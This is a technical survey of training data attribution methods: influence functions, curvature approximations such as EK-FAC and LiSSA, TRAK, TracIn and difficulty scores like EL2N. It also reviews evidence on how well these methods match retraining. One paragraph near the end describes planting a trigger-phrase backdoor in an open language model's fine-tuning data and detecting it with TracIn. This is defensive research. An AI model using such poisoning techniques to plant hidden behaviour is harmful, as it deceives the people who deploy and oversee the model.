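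*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) derives the size of the error for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. With $d$ features and $n$ points, where $n$ is much larger than $d^2$, the Newton step for removing one average point differs from the retrained parameters by about $d/n^2$. The influence estimate differs from them by about $d^{3/2}/n^2$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or about 23 for 512 features. These rates ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees required the loss to be strongly curved everywhere, which is false for logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters. The new proof requires strong curvature only near the Newton step.

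The correction still requires the inverse Hessian, which is the main obstacle for a large neural network. The experiments covered only logistic regression.

### Approximating the curvature of a large model

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, or a trillion entries for a million parameters, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. But the formula needs only the product of the inverse with one vector. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual order of calculation, which is to multiply the validation gradient by the inverse once, store the result, and take its dot product with the gradient of each training point. The number of training points affects only the last step.

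**Damping** adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which raises every curvature by $\lambda$. Without it, inverting the Hessian multiplies the gradient by 1,000 along a direction with a curvature of 0.001, so a little noise there can dominate the score. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the multiplier falls to 91, while the multiplier for a direction with a curvature of 1 hardly changes. However, the estimate then misses some of the real movement of the parameters along flat directions. In a model with one parameter, damping shrinks all estimates by the same factor. With more parameters, the choice of $\lambda$ can change the ranking.

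Damping alone may not be enough, because the loss can have directions of negative curvature when the network has not reached a minimum. Most methods replace the Hessian with the **Gauss–Newton** matrix, which treats the network as linear near its current parameters. It keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and discards the curvature of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The matrix has no negative curvature, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The discarded part is small when the network fits every training example almost perfectly, but can be large earlier in training.

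Koh and Liang used an iterative method, LiSSA, to approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient. In one dimension, to divide 1 by 0.5, the method starts at 1 and repeatedly replaces the current number $r$ with $1+(1-0.5)r$. This gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. If the curvature is 0.001 instead of 0.5, the method is 63% of the way to the answer after 1,000 steps, but adding damping of 0.01 lets it settle within a few hundred. In a network, each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the calculation must be repeated for every new validation measure.

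**EK-FAC**, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, builds a reusable inverse instead. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and simplifies it in three steps:

1. Set all curvature between different layers to zero, so that each layer has its own smaller matrix to invert.
2. Within a layer, treat the inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. The curvature linking two weights is then a number for their two inputs multiplied by a number for their two outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights and would need a matrix of 280 trillion entries. Two matrices of 17 million entries each replace it.
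3. Keep the directions that these two matrices define, but measure the actual size of the gradients along each one. This is the eigenvalue correction, and the older K-FAC method omits it.

The stored matrices take about three times as much memory as the layer's weights if the layer is square, and more if its numbers of inputs and outputs differ greatly. The correction adjusts the curvature along each direction but can't change the directions. Block-diagonal EK-FAC is still used, for example in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026).

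Hong and colleagues measured how much each simplification reduces the estimate's accuracy. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data, and checked how well each version of the estimate predicted the effect of omitting the other half. Accuracy generally fell with each simplification. The table shows how much each step from the full Hessian to K-FAC contributed to the total loss of accuracy for an eight-layer network.

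| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factored layers (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Gauss–Newton is a poor substitute for the Hessian early in training and a good one near convergence, as the theory predicts. Near convergence, the largest error comes from ignoring the links between layers. The networks were tiny and the study used no damping, so the exact share of error from each approximation may not carry over to a language model. But the eigenvalue correction takes little compute and helped at every stage, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also reports better influence estimates with it than without. That paper's method uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative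 solver, which recovers some of what EK-FAC discards.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, treating all weights outside the feed-forward layers as fixed. On smaller models they found it about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster when there were several validation measures. They compared the estimates with the solution of a modified objective that keeps the parameters near their trained values, because retraining would have taken too much compute.

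Once the inverse is tractable, computing the training gradients is the main expense. Computing one for every sequence in a language model's training data costs as much as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. One of their remedies was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the text under study, which misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. The other was to compress the vectors for many validation texts, with negligible error, so that they could hold them all in memory and compute each training gradient once for all of them.

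### Random projection and gradient similarity

Shortening the gradients also makes the problem smaller. **TRAK** multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces millions of numbers to perhaps a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The curvature matrix is then small enough to invert directly. TRAK also treats the trained network as linear in its parameters, which Rubinstein and Hopkins describe as replacing the network with a related logistic regression. It averages the scores over several trained models.

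The method discards the network's nonlinearity and adds random error, which falls as the projected gradients are given more dimensions. Unlike EK-FAC, it can include curvature between layers. Most of the computation goes into training the extra models and computing a gradient for every training point in each of them. Storage is manageable, since a million gradients of 4,096 numbers take about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

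**Gradient similarity** scores a training point by the dot product of its gradient with the validation gradient. This is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, so it requires one gradient per training point and no inverse Hessian. Ignoring curvature leaves the ranking unchanged when there is a single parameter, as in the four-point example, but can reverse it when there are two. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, and the validation gradient is (1, 1). A training point with gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a dot product of 1. Dividing by the curvature changes these to 0.02 and 1. The rest of the data already determines the first parameter closely, so removing the first point would barely change the model.

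Grosse and colleagues found that gradient similarity was less accurate than both LiSSA and EK-FAC on every task they tried. For a language model with 810 million parameters, the sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the text under study, while those with the highest gradient dot products had no noticeable relationship to it.

### Following the training run

Everything so far uses the gradients of a finished model. Hammoudeh and Lowd distinguish such static estimators from dynamic ones, which use the parameters from different stages of training. **TracIn** is the simplest dynamic method. If training takes a step on point $i$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)$, which lowers the validation loss by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these reductions:

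$$\text{TracIn}_i = \sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t).$$

In practice, the sum runs over a few saved copies of the model, so ten copies require ten gradients per training point. The method does not require an inverse Hessian or assume that the model has reached a minimum of the loss, but it ignores how later training changes the effect of an earlier step.

SGD-influence, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, includes that effect. It estimates what would happen to the final validation loss if one training step, $t^*$, had left out the point:

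$$\eta_{t^*}\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\right]\nabla L(z_i,\theta_{t^*}).$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch at step $t$, and $T$ is the end of training. Each later step multiplies the original disturbance by one factor in the brackets. If the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1 in some direction, a disturbance in that direction shrinks by a tenth at every step, so 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, whereas TracIn would count all of it. This quantity differs from the ordinary leave-one-out value because the point is removed from only one step, and the other batches and their order stay the same.

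Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with actual retraining and found that one large source of error was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. SGD-influence assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Omitting a point also changes the averages used in later steps, so Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that follows AdamW. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

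| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer helped in every setting, but some of the correlations remained very low at the higher learning rates. Almost all of the remaining error came from treating each parameter update as linear, while rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. A higher learning rate makes each step larger and the linear approximation worse, and the errors accumulate over later steps. Estimates were therefore much better for points used near the end of training than for points used early on,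 and rankings within a batch at the very end were almost perfect.

Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of the error in each point's score that can be computed without retraining. On the MNIST digits, its Spearman correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so a user could identify the less reliable scores before acting on them. Another option is to estimate each point's effect only a few steps ahead and choose data during training. For the small network, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. Looking further ahead captures more of a point's effect but also adds approximation error, which eventually outweighs the gain.

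## What influence estimates measure in neural networks

Most users read an influence estimate as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without a given training point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters comes close to meeting the formula's assumptions, but neural networks generally don't, so only experiments can show whether the prediction is accurate for them.

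### Comparing estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang reported good agreement between influence estimates and retraining for one image network with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a much wider range of networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, and a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They took the test flower with the highest loss, retrained without each of the most influential training flowers in turn, and compared the measured ranking of influence with the estimated one. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, the Spearman correlation was 0.97. Without it the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding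 layers also lowered it.

Later experiments used larger image classifiers. The table gives Spearman correlations for the 40 most influential training images, using either the test image with the highest loss or one with a median loss. ResNet50 is the deepest network.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
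|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Agreement was generally worse for the deeper networks and for the median test image. Weight decay improved agreement on MNIST but reduced it for VGG13 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With only 40 points, two unrelated rankings would give a correlation beyond ±0.16 about a third of the time, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

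Agreement also varied with the choice of training points. For the small network, it was much worse among images at the 30th percentile of influence than among the most influential ones. This is a problem for pruning, which depends on the order of points near the bottom of the list.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images in the experiment. The retraining itself was unreliable. Training the original model on all the data for two more epochs lowered the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, a change that could easily hide the effect of a single training image.

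Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times per setting and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer, which is a convex problem much like logistic regression, so depth may have mattered less. On larger networks, they too found that agreement fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

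Epifano and colleagues also questioned how researchers test influence estimates. In one comparison, two sets of estimates had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with retraining, but only one tracked the sizes of the true changes. Like Basu and colleagues, they saved time by retraining from the trained parameters instead of from scratch. During this retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped about on MNIST, as if the model had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had checked the shortcut and found its results close to those of retraining from scratch, but Epifano and colleagues doubted that this holds for large datasets. They concluded that the poor correlations may come from the tests rather than from the influence estimates.

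### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts.

The **warm-start gap** is the difference between the results of retraining from fresh parameters (a cold start) and retraining from the trained ones (a warm start). For example, a model might have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and two training points with losses $(a-1)^2$ and $(b-1)^2$. Training ends at $a=b=1$. Training from scratch without the second point leaves $b$ at 0, so the loss on that point is 1. Resuming from the trained model without the second point changes nothing, because the remaining loss is already zero. The influence estimate is also zero, since the point's gradient is zero at $b=1$. A network with more parameters than training points can have many directions like $b$.

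The **proximity gap** comes from damping. Damping of strength $\lambda$ has the same effect as retraining with a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance from the trained parameters. The estimate therefore describes a retraining that tends to stay close to those parameters.

The **non-convergence gap** appears when training stops before the minimum, as it often does. Retraining without a point then also finishes the interrupted training, so the measured change combines the effect of removing the point with the effect of training further. In the earlier example of a line through four points, suppose training had stopped at a slope of 0.3, where the validation loss is 1.960. Continuing to the minimum lowers the loss to 1.138 with A included (slope 0.467) and to 1.218 without it (slope 0.448), so A is helpful. But comparing the stopped model with the one retrained without A makes A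 look harmful, because the extra training lowered the loss from 1.960 to 1.218.

The last two parts are **linearisation error**, which comes from the straight-line approximation, and **solver error**, which comes from the approximate inverse Hessian. Bae and colleagues regard only these two as errors. The first three are differences between the quantity users want and the one the formula approximates.

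They measured the five parts by deleting 20 random training points, one at a time. For each deletion, they started with retraining from scratch and changed one condition at a time until they reached the influence estimate, recording how far the model's outputs moved at each stage. The rows below have different output scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
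|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In the neural networks, the first three parts are far larger than the last two, so approximating the Hessian better would remove very little of the disagreement. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

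### The proximal Bregman response

If influence estimates do not approximate retraining, they may still approximate something else. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response. It is the answer to a different training problem, which starts from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n D_j(\theta,\hat\theta)\;-\;\frac1n L(z_i,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

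The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on point $i$, and the third is the damping penalty. In the first term, $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a function rises above its tangent line. Let $f_j$ be the model's output on point $j$ and $\ell_j$ the loss as a function of that output. Then

$$D_j(\theta,\hat\theta)=\ell_j(f_j(\theta))-\ell_j(f_j(\hat\theta))-\nabla\ell_j(f_j(\hat\theta))^\top\big(f_j(\theta)-f_j(\hat\theta)\big).$$

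For squared loss, this is the squared change in the prediction. It is zero at $\hat\theta$, so the trained parameters count as optimal even if training stopped early. In effect, the trained model's predictions replace the training labels.

For the line stopped at a slope of 0.3, the response to removing A with no damping is a slope of 0.276. This raises the validation loss from 1.960 to 2.098, so A correctly counts as helpful. If training had reached the minimum, the response would equal the leave-one-out result exactly.

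The next table gives the Spearman correlations between influence estimates of the change in test loss and the change under each kind of retraining, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | From scratch | From the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
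| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The estimates correlate well with the response, though only modestly for LeNet, and are unrelated to the results of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues also recovered some agreement with a simpler correction. They continued training twice from the same parameters, once with the point and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels much of the effect of training for longer. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this raised the correlation from −0.14 to 0.53.

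### Pruning and retraining from scratch

Bae and colleagues argue that the usual applications do not need exact leave-one-out values, and they support this with a test on mislabelled images. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images in a small MNIST set and ranked all the images by self-influence. When they computed self-influence from the proximal Bregman response, the top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions gave similar results.

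If someone prunes a dataset and trains a new model from scratch on what remains, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps are all errors in the prediction. In the two-parameter example, the second point has an influence estimate of zero because the model already fits it, but a new model trained without that point would never learn $b$. The response describes a model that has learned from a point and then partly unlearns it, which may be what matters for editing an existing model.

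The estimates may still be useful for pruning despite their near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues retrained only once per deleted point, and the average over many runs might agree better with the estimates. But pruning removes many points at once, and when Bae and colleagues deleted a larger share of the data, the warm-start gap grew and the linearisation error rose sharply.

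### Damping and the choice of layers

Damping can reverse a ranking. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 0.001 along the second, and the validation gradient is (1, 1). Point P has gradient (1, 0) and point Q has gradient (0, 0.01). With $\lambda=0.001$, P scores about 1 and Q scores 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, P scores 0.91 and Q scores 0.10. The order switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.009. Q's effect depends on a large movement along the second parameter, where the loss is nearly flat, and strong damping prevents that movement.

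No setting makes every error small. In experiments by Bae and colleagues, stronger damping reduced the solver and linearisation errors but widened the proximity gap. Stopping the iterative LiSSA method early has an effect similar to damping, so the effective damping may be stronger than the user set.

With large language models, users often save computation by computing gradients for only some layers. This treats the other layers as fixed, although retraining would change them too. Yeh and colleagues had recommended using the first layer, which converts words into vectors. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested that advice on eight language tasks with added label noise. They scored the training examples using different groups of layers, removed the 30% with the lowest influence scores, retrained, and repeated everything with ten seeds.

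For Mistral 7B, a mid-sized open model, filtering with the best layers gave test accuracies 10 to 15% higher than filtering with the worst. The early and middle attention layers usually did best, and the final classification layer usually did worst. Scores from early, middle and late layers agreed only weakly on which examples were harmful. For the smaller Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers did better than removing examples at random, even though the scores flagged many of the mislabelled ones.

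The method of combining layers also matters. Usually their scores are averaged, so a few large values can dominate. Vitel and Chhabra instead take a vote across layers and validation examples to find the training examples with the lowest influence. On Mistral 7B, this moved one method's classification-layer scores from twelfth place to joint first.

### Behaviour, intervention and training process

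These results suggest that an influence score has no definite meaning until one specifies the effect it is supposed to estimate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, make this explicit with three choices:

- The behaviour $B$ is the number whose change matters, such as the loss on a test example.
- The intervention is what happens to the training point, for instance removal or extra weight.
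- The training process is how the model responds, such as one gradient step or full retraining.

If $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters that result from intervening on training point $i$, the point's influence on a test example $q$ is the expected change $\mathbb E[B(q;\theta_i)-B(q;\hat\theta)]$. Two methods can therefore disagree because one approximates its target poorly or because they estimate different quantities.

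To separate these causes, Li and colleagues used logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images. The training loss then has a single minimum, and they could compute the effects very accurately. They changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the table, the logit is the model's score for a class before it converts scores to probabilities, and the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

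| Choice | Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and margin | 0.747 | 0.934 |
| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 |
| Intervention | Removal and slight extra weight | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| Intervention | Removal and large extra weight | 0.771 | 0.593 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 |
| Training process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.384 |

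The last row compares the reasoning behind gradient similarity with that behind influence functions, and the two rankings are almost unrelated. Random seeds and multiple minima can't explain this, because the model has a unique optimum. Removing points and giving them slightly more weight produced closely matching rankings, but the sign of the effect matched for only 78% of points, which is a problem for anyone who keeps all the points with positive values and drops the rest.

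In a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, the ranking of training images by the effect of removing them was unrelated to their ranking by the effect of giving them extra weight, with $\tau$ between −0.05 and 0.06. Removing one of 10,000 images has such a small effect that imprecise retraining may partly explain the mismatch.

The choice of behaviour also changes how well the scores find bad data. Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and scored each image by its estimated harm to predictions on 5,000 correctly labelled ones. The table gives the share of the top-ranked 10% that were mislabelled. With random selection, the share was about 20%.

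| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 51% | 39% | 51% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 65% | 49% | 78% |

Most work uses the loss by default, but it did not give the best result for any of the three methods. Switching from the loss to the logit improved results for TracIn and worsened them for the other two, so there is no general replacement. Li and colleagues then removed the top 10% of training examples and retrained from scratch. Test accuracy rose by 3.20 percentage points with TracIn and the logit, by 1.06 with TracIn and the loss, and by 2.21 with influence functions and the margin, while random removal lowered it. Influence-based scores can therefore improve a model trained from scratch, at least when the dataset contains many wrong labels and there is a large clean set for measuring harm.

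They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 5,000 science questions. They had poisoned 500 of these examples by pairing a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer, and the model learned to give the wrong answer on 81% of new prompts with the trigger in that context. When TracIn ranked training examples by their influence on the logit of the answer, 84% of the top 10% were poisoned, compared with 50% when it ranked them by their influence on the loss over the whole response. Removing the examples selected using the logit cut the trigger's success rate to about 5%, as low as removing all the poisoned examples did.

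Pruning removes a whole set of points before a new training run, and the effect of interest is the change in the model's performance on new data. None of the low-compute estimates measures exactly this effect, so they need to be tested by pruning the data and retraining.

### Tracing what GPT-2-type models learned

Influence estimates have another common use, which is to find the text that taught a language model something. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on models of the GPT-2 type, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The test had three steps:

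1. Find the training sentences with some property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
2. Present pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "himself" and "herself" after "The boy hurt". Keep the pairs where the full model prefers the correct sentence and the filtered model does not.
3. Score about 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the wrong one. Count how many of the top ten have the property.

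They studied four points of grammar and facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For facts, a training sentence counted as relevant if it mentioned both names. On average, relevant sentences scored higher than others in most settings, but their share of the top ten varied a great deal. In the largest model, up to 86% of the best method's top ten were relevant for quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars"). The figure was at most 51% for word order in questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts it was at most 35%, and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

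A standard keyword search, BM25, found relevant sentences for reflexive pronouns 100% of the time and matched the best influence method on questions, but it did worse on the other points of grammar. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best on all four points, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

On the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences for a fact mentioned both names, while 66% mentioned just one. Many were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues think this happens because they scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

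Some sentences without the property may still have taught the model something relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences of this kind lowered grammatical accuracy more than removing random sentences did. For facts, removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model evidently learned many answers from other text.

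That explanation is weaker for the 261 Wikipedia facts used in the influence test, since the filtered model failed on all of them. Removing the sentences seems to have caused these failures, yet most of the top-ranked text did not mention both names. Some of that text may still have been removed, because the filter also took out sentences that mentioned only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. The experiment used one seed per setting and did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences, so it can't show how many of the apparent misses were real influences.

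## Scores read directly from a point's own loss

Difficulty scores measure only how hard a training point is for the model, so the user has to decide whether hard points are worth keeping.

### The main scores

The simplest score is the loss itself. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two alternatives, EL2N and GraNd. EL2N is the length of the error vector. If $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities for all classes, and $y$ is a list with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere, then

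$$\text{EL2N} = \mathbb E\,\lVert p-y\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over several training runs. Suppose a single model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three classes.

| Recorded label | Error vector | EL2N | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Class 2 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) | 1.07 | 1.61 |
| Class 3 | (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 1.16 | 2.30 |

EL2N can't exceed $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41, while the loss has no upper limit. EL2N also depends on how the model spreads its probability over the wrong classes. If the label is class 3, the predictions (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) have the same loss, but their EL2N scores are 1.27 and 1.10.

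GraNd is the length of the loss gradient, $\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla L(z_i,\theta_t)\rVert_2$, again averaged over runs, with $\theta_t$ the parameters at time $t$ in training. The two scores are closely related, because the gradient of the loss is a sum over classes,

$$\nabla L = \sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,\nabla f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the model's logit for class $k$. If the logit gradients $\nabla f_k$ are at right angles to each other and equally long for all classes and points, GraNd is a constant times EL2N. In experiments by Paul and colleagues, this became a good approximation after a few epochs. EL2N is easier to compute because it requires only the model's predictions.

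In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) count forgetting events, which occur when the model classifies a training point correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. They check a point only when it comes up in a training batch, because checking every point after every step would take too long. A point with the record wrong, right, right, wrong, right has a count of 1. A point that the model never gets right has no forgetting events, but they treat its count as infinite. The count was zero in all five runs for 91.7% of the training images in MNIST and 31.3% of those in CIFAR-10, so the score can't rank those images within either dataset.

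For text, the usual score is perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(z)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{j}-\ln P(t_j\mid t_{<j})\Big),$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens and $P(t_j\mid t_{<j})$ is the model's probability for a token given the ones before it. A text of three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. Ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by average loss per token.

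### The link between gradient norm and influence

Paul and colleagues justify GraNd with a bound on the effect of a single training step. Suppose the step uses the whole training set, so the parameters move by $-\eta\sum_j g_j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_j$ is the gradient for point $j$. Leaving out point $j$ changes the loss on any other example, with gradient $g_*$, by about $\eta\,g_*^\top g_j$, the same product that TracIn adds up over training, and

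$$|\eta\,g_*^\top g_j|\;\le\;\eta\,\lVert g_*\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert.$$

The factor $\eta\lVert g_*\rVert$ is the same for every training point, so ranking points by gradient norm ranks them by the largest effect they could have in this step. A point with a large gradient can still have little effect, because its gradient may be at right angles to $g_*$ or the gradients of other training points may cancel it.

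The bound also has no sign. The following table returns to the line through four points, where D has the wrong label.

| Point | Loss | Size of gradient | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.284 | 1.07 | +0.080 |
| B | 1.138 | 4.27 | +0.377 |
| C | 2.560 | 9.60 | +1.184 |
| D | 3.484 | 14.93 | −1.138 |

The two points with the largest losses and gradients are C, the most helpful point, and D, the only harmful one. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient step on C lowers the validation loss by about 0.04, and a step on D raises it by about 0.06. Training on only the harder half of the data, C and D, gives a slope of 0.36 and a validation loss of 1.638, which is worse than the 1.138 from all four points. Training on only A and B gives a perfect fit.

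The score is also limited to one step, so, as with influence estimates, a point the model has already learned can score near zero even if it would be needed to train a new model. This is a reason to compute the score early in training.

### Pruning image datasets

The original experiments removed the lowest-scoring images and retrained from scratch.

| Data | Score | Share kept | Test accuracy compared with all the data |
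|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Forgetting count | 20% | Maintained |
| CIFAR-10 | Forgetting count | 70% | About the same (96.0% with all the data) |
| CIFAR-10 | Forgetting count | 65% | Less than 0.2 points lower |
| CIFAR-10 | EL2N | 50% | Slightly higher |
| CIFAR-100 | EL2N | 75% | No loss, or 1% lower |

The first three results come from Toneva and colleagues, and the last two, both for CIFAR-100, come from Paul and colleagues. In both studies, subsets chosen by score gave better accuracy than random subsets of the same size.

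For these EL2N results, Paul and colleagues trained ten networks for 20 epochs each, a total of 200 epochs, which is as much as one full training run. They then trained on the pruned data for as many steps as on the full data, so with half the images removed, the network saw each remaining image twice as often. The experiment therefore shows that a network can do without half of the images, but the procedure saves computation only if someone reuses the subset to train later models.

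Paul and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by difficulty, using EL2N, and trained on successive windows of the ranking, each holding 40% of the images. Accuracy rose as the window moved toward harder images, then fell when it included the very hardest. The best window left out about 500 of the hardest images, and considerably more when some labels were wrong. With 50% windows and the original labels, leaving out the hardest images no longer helped. Accuracy dropped sharply when they kept only a small share of the images, all from the hardest end of the ranking. They suspect that such a subset misses whole groups of ordinary images that appear in the test set.

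### The failed result for untrained networks

The first version of the 2021 paper also reported that GraNd worked at initialisation, before any training. This would have meant that random networks contain useful information about which examples matter. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, suspected a simpler relationship. In a linear classifier, the gradient norm for an input $x$ is exactly

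$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert = \lVert p-y\rVert\cdot\lVert x\rVert.$$

An untrained model gives every class roughly the same probability, so the first factor is nearly constant and GraNd ranks images by $\lVert x\rVert$, the Euclidean norm of their pixel values. Kirsch found a strong rank correlation between GraNd and this norm on CIFAR-10 in three separate implementations. In pruning tests with two of those implementations, neither score beat random selection.

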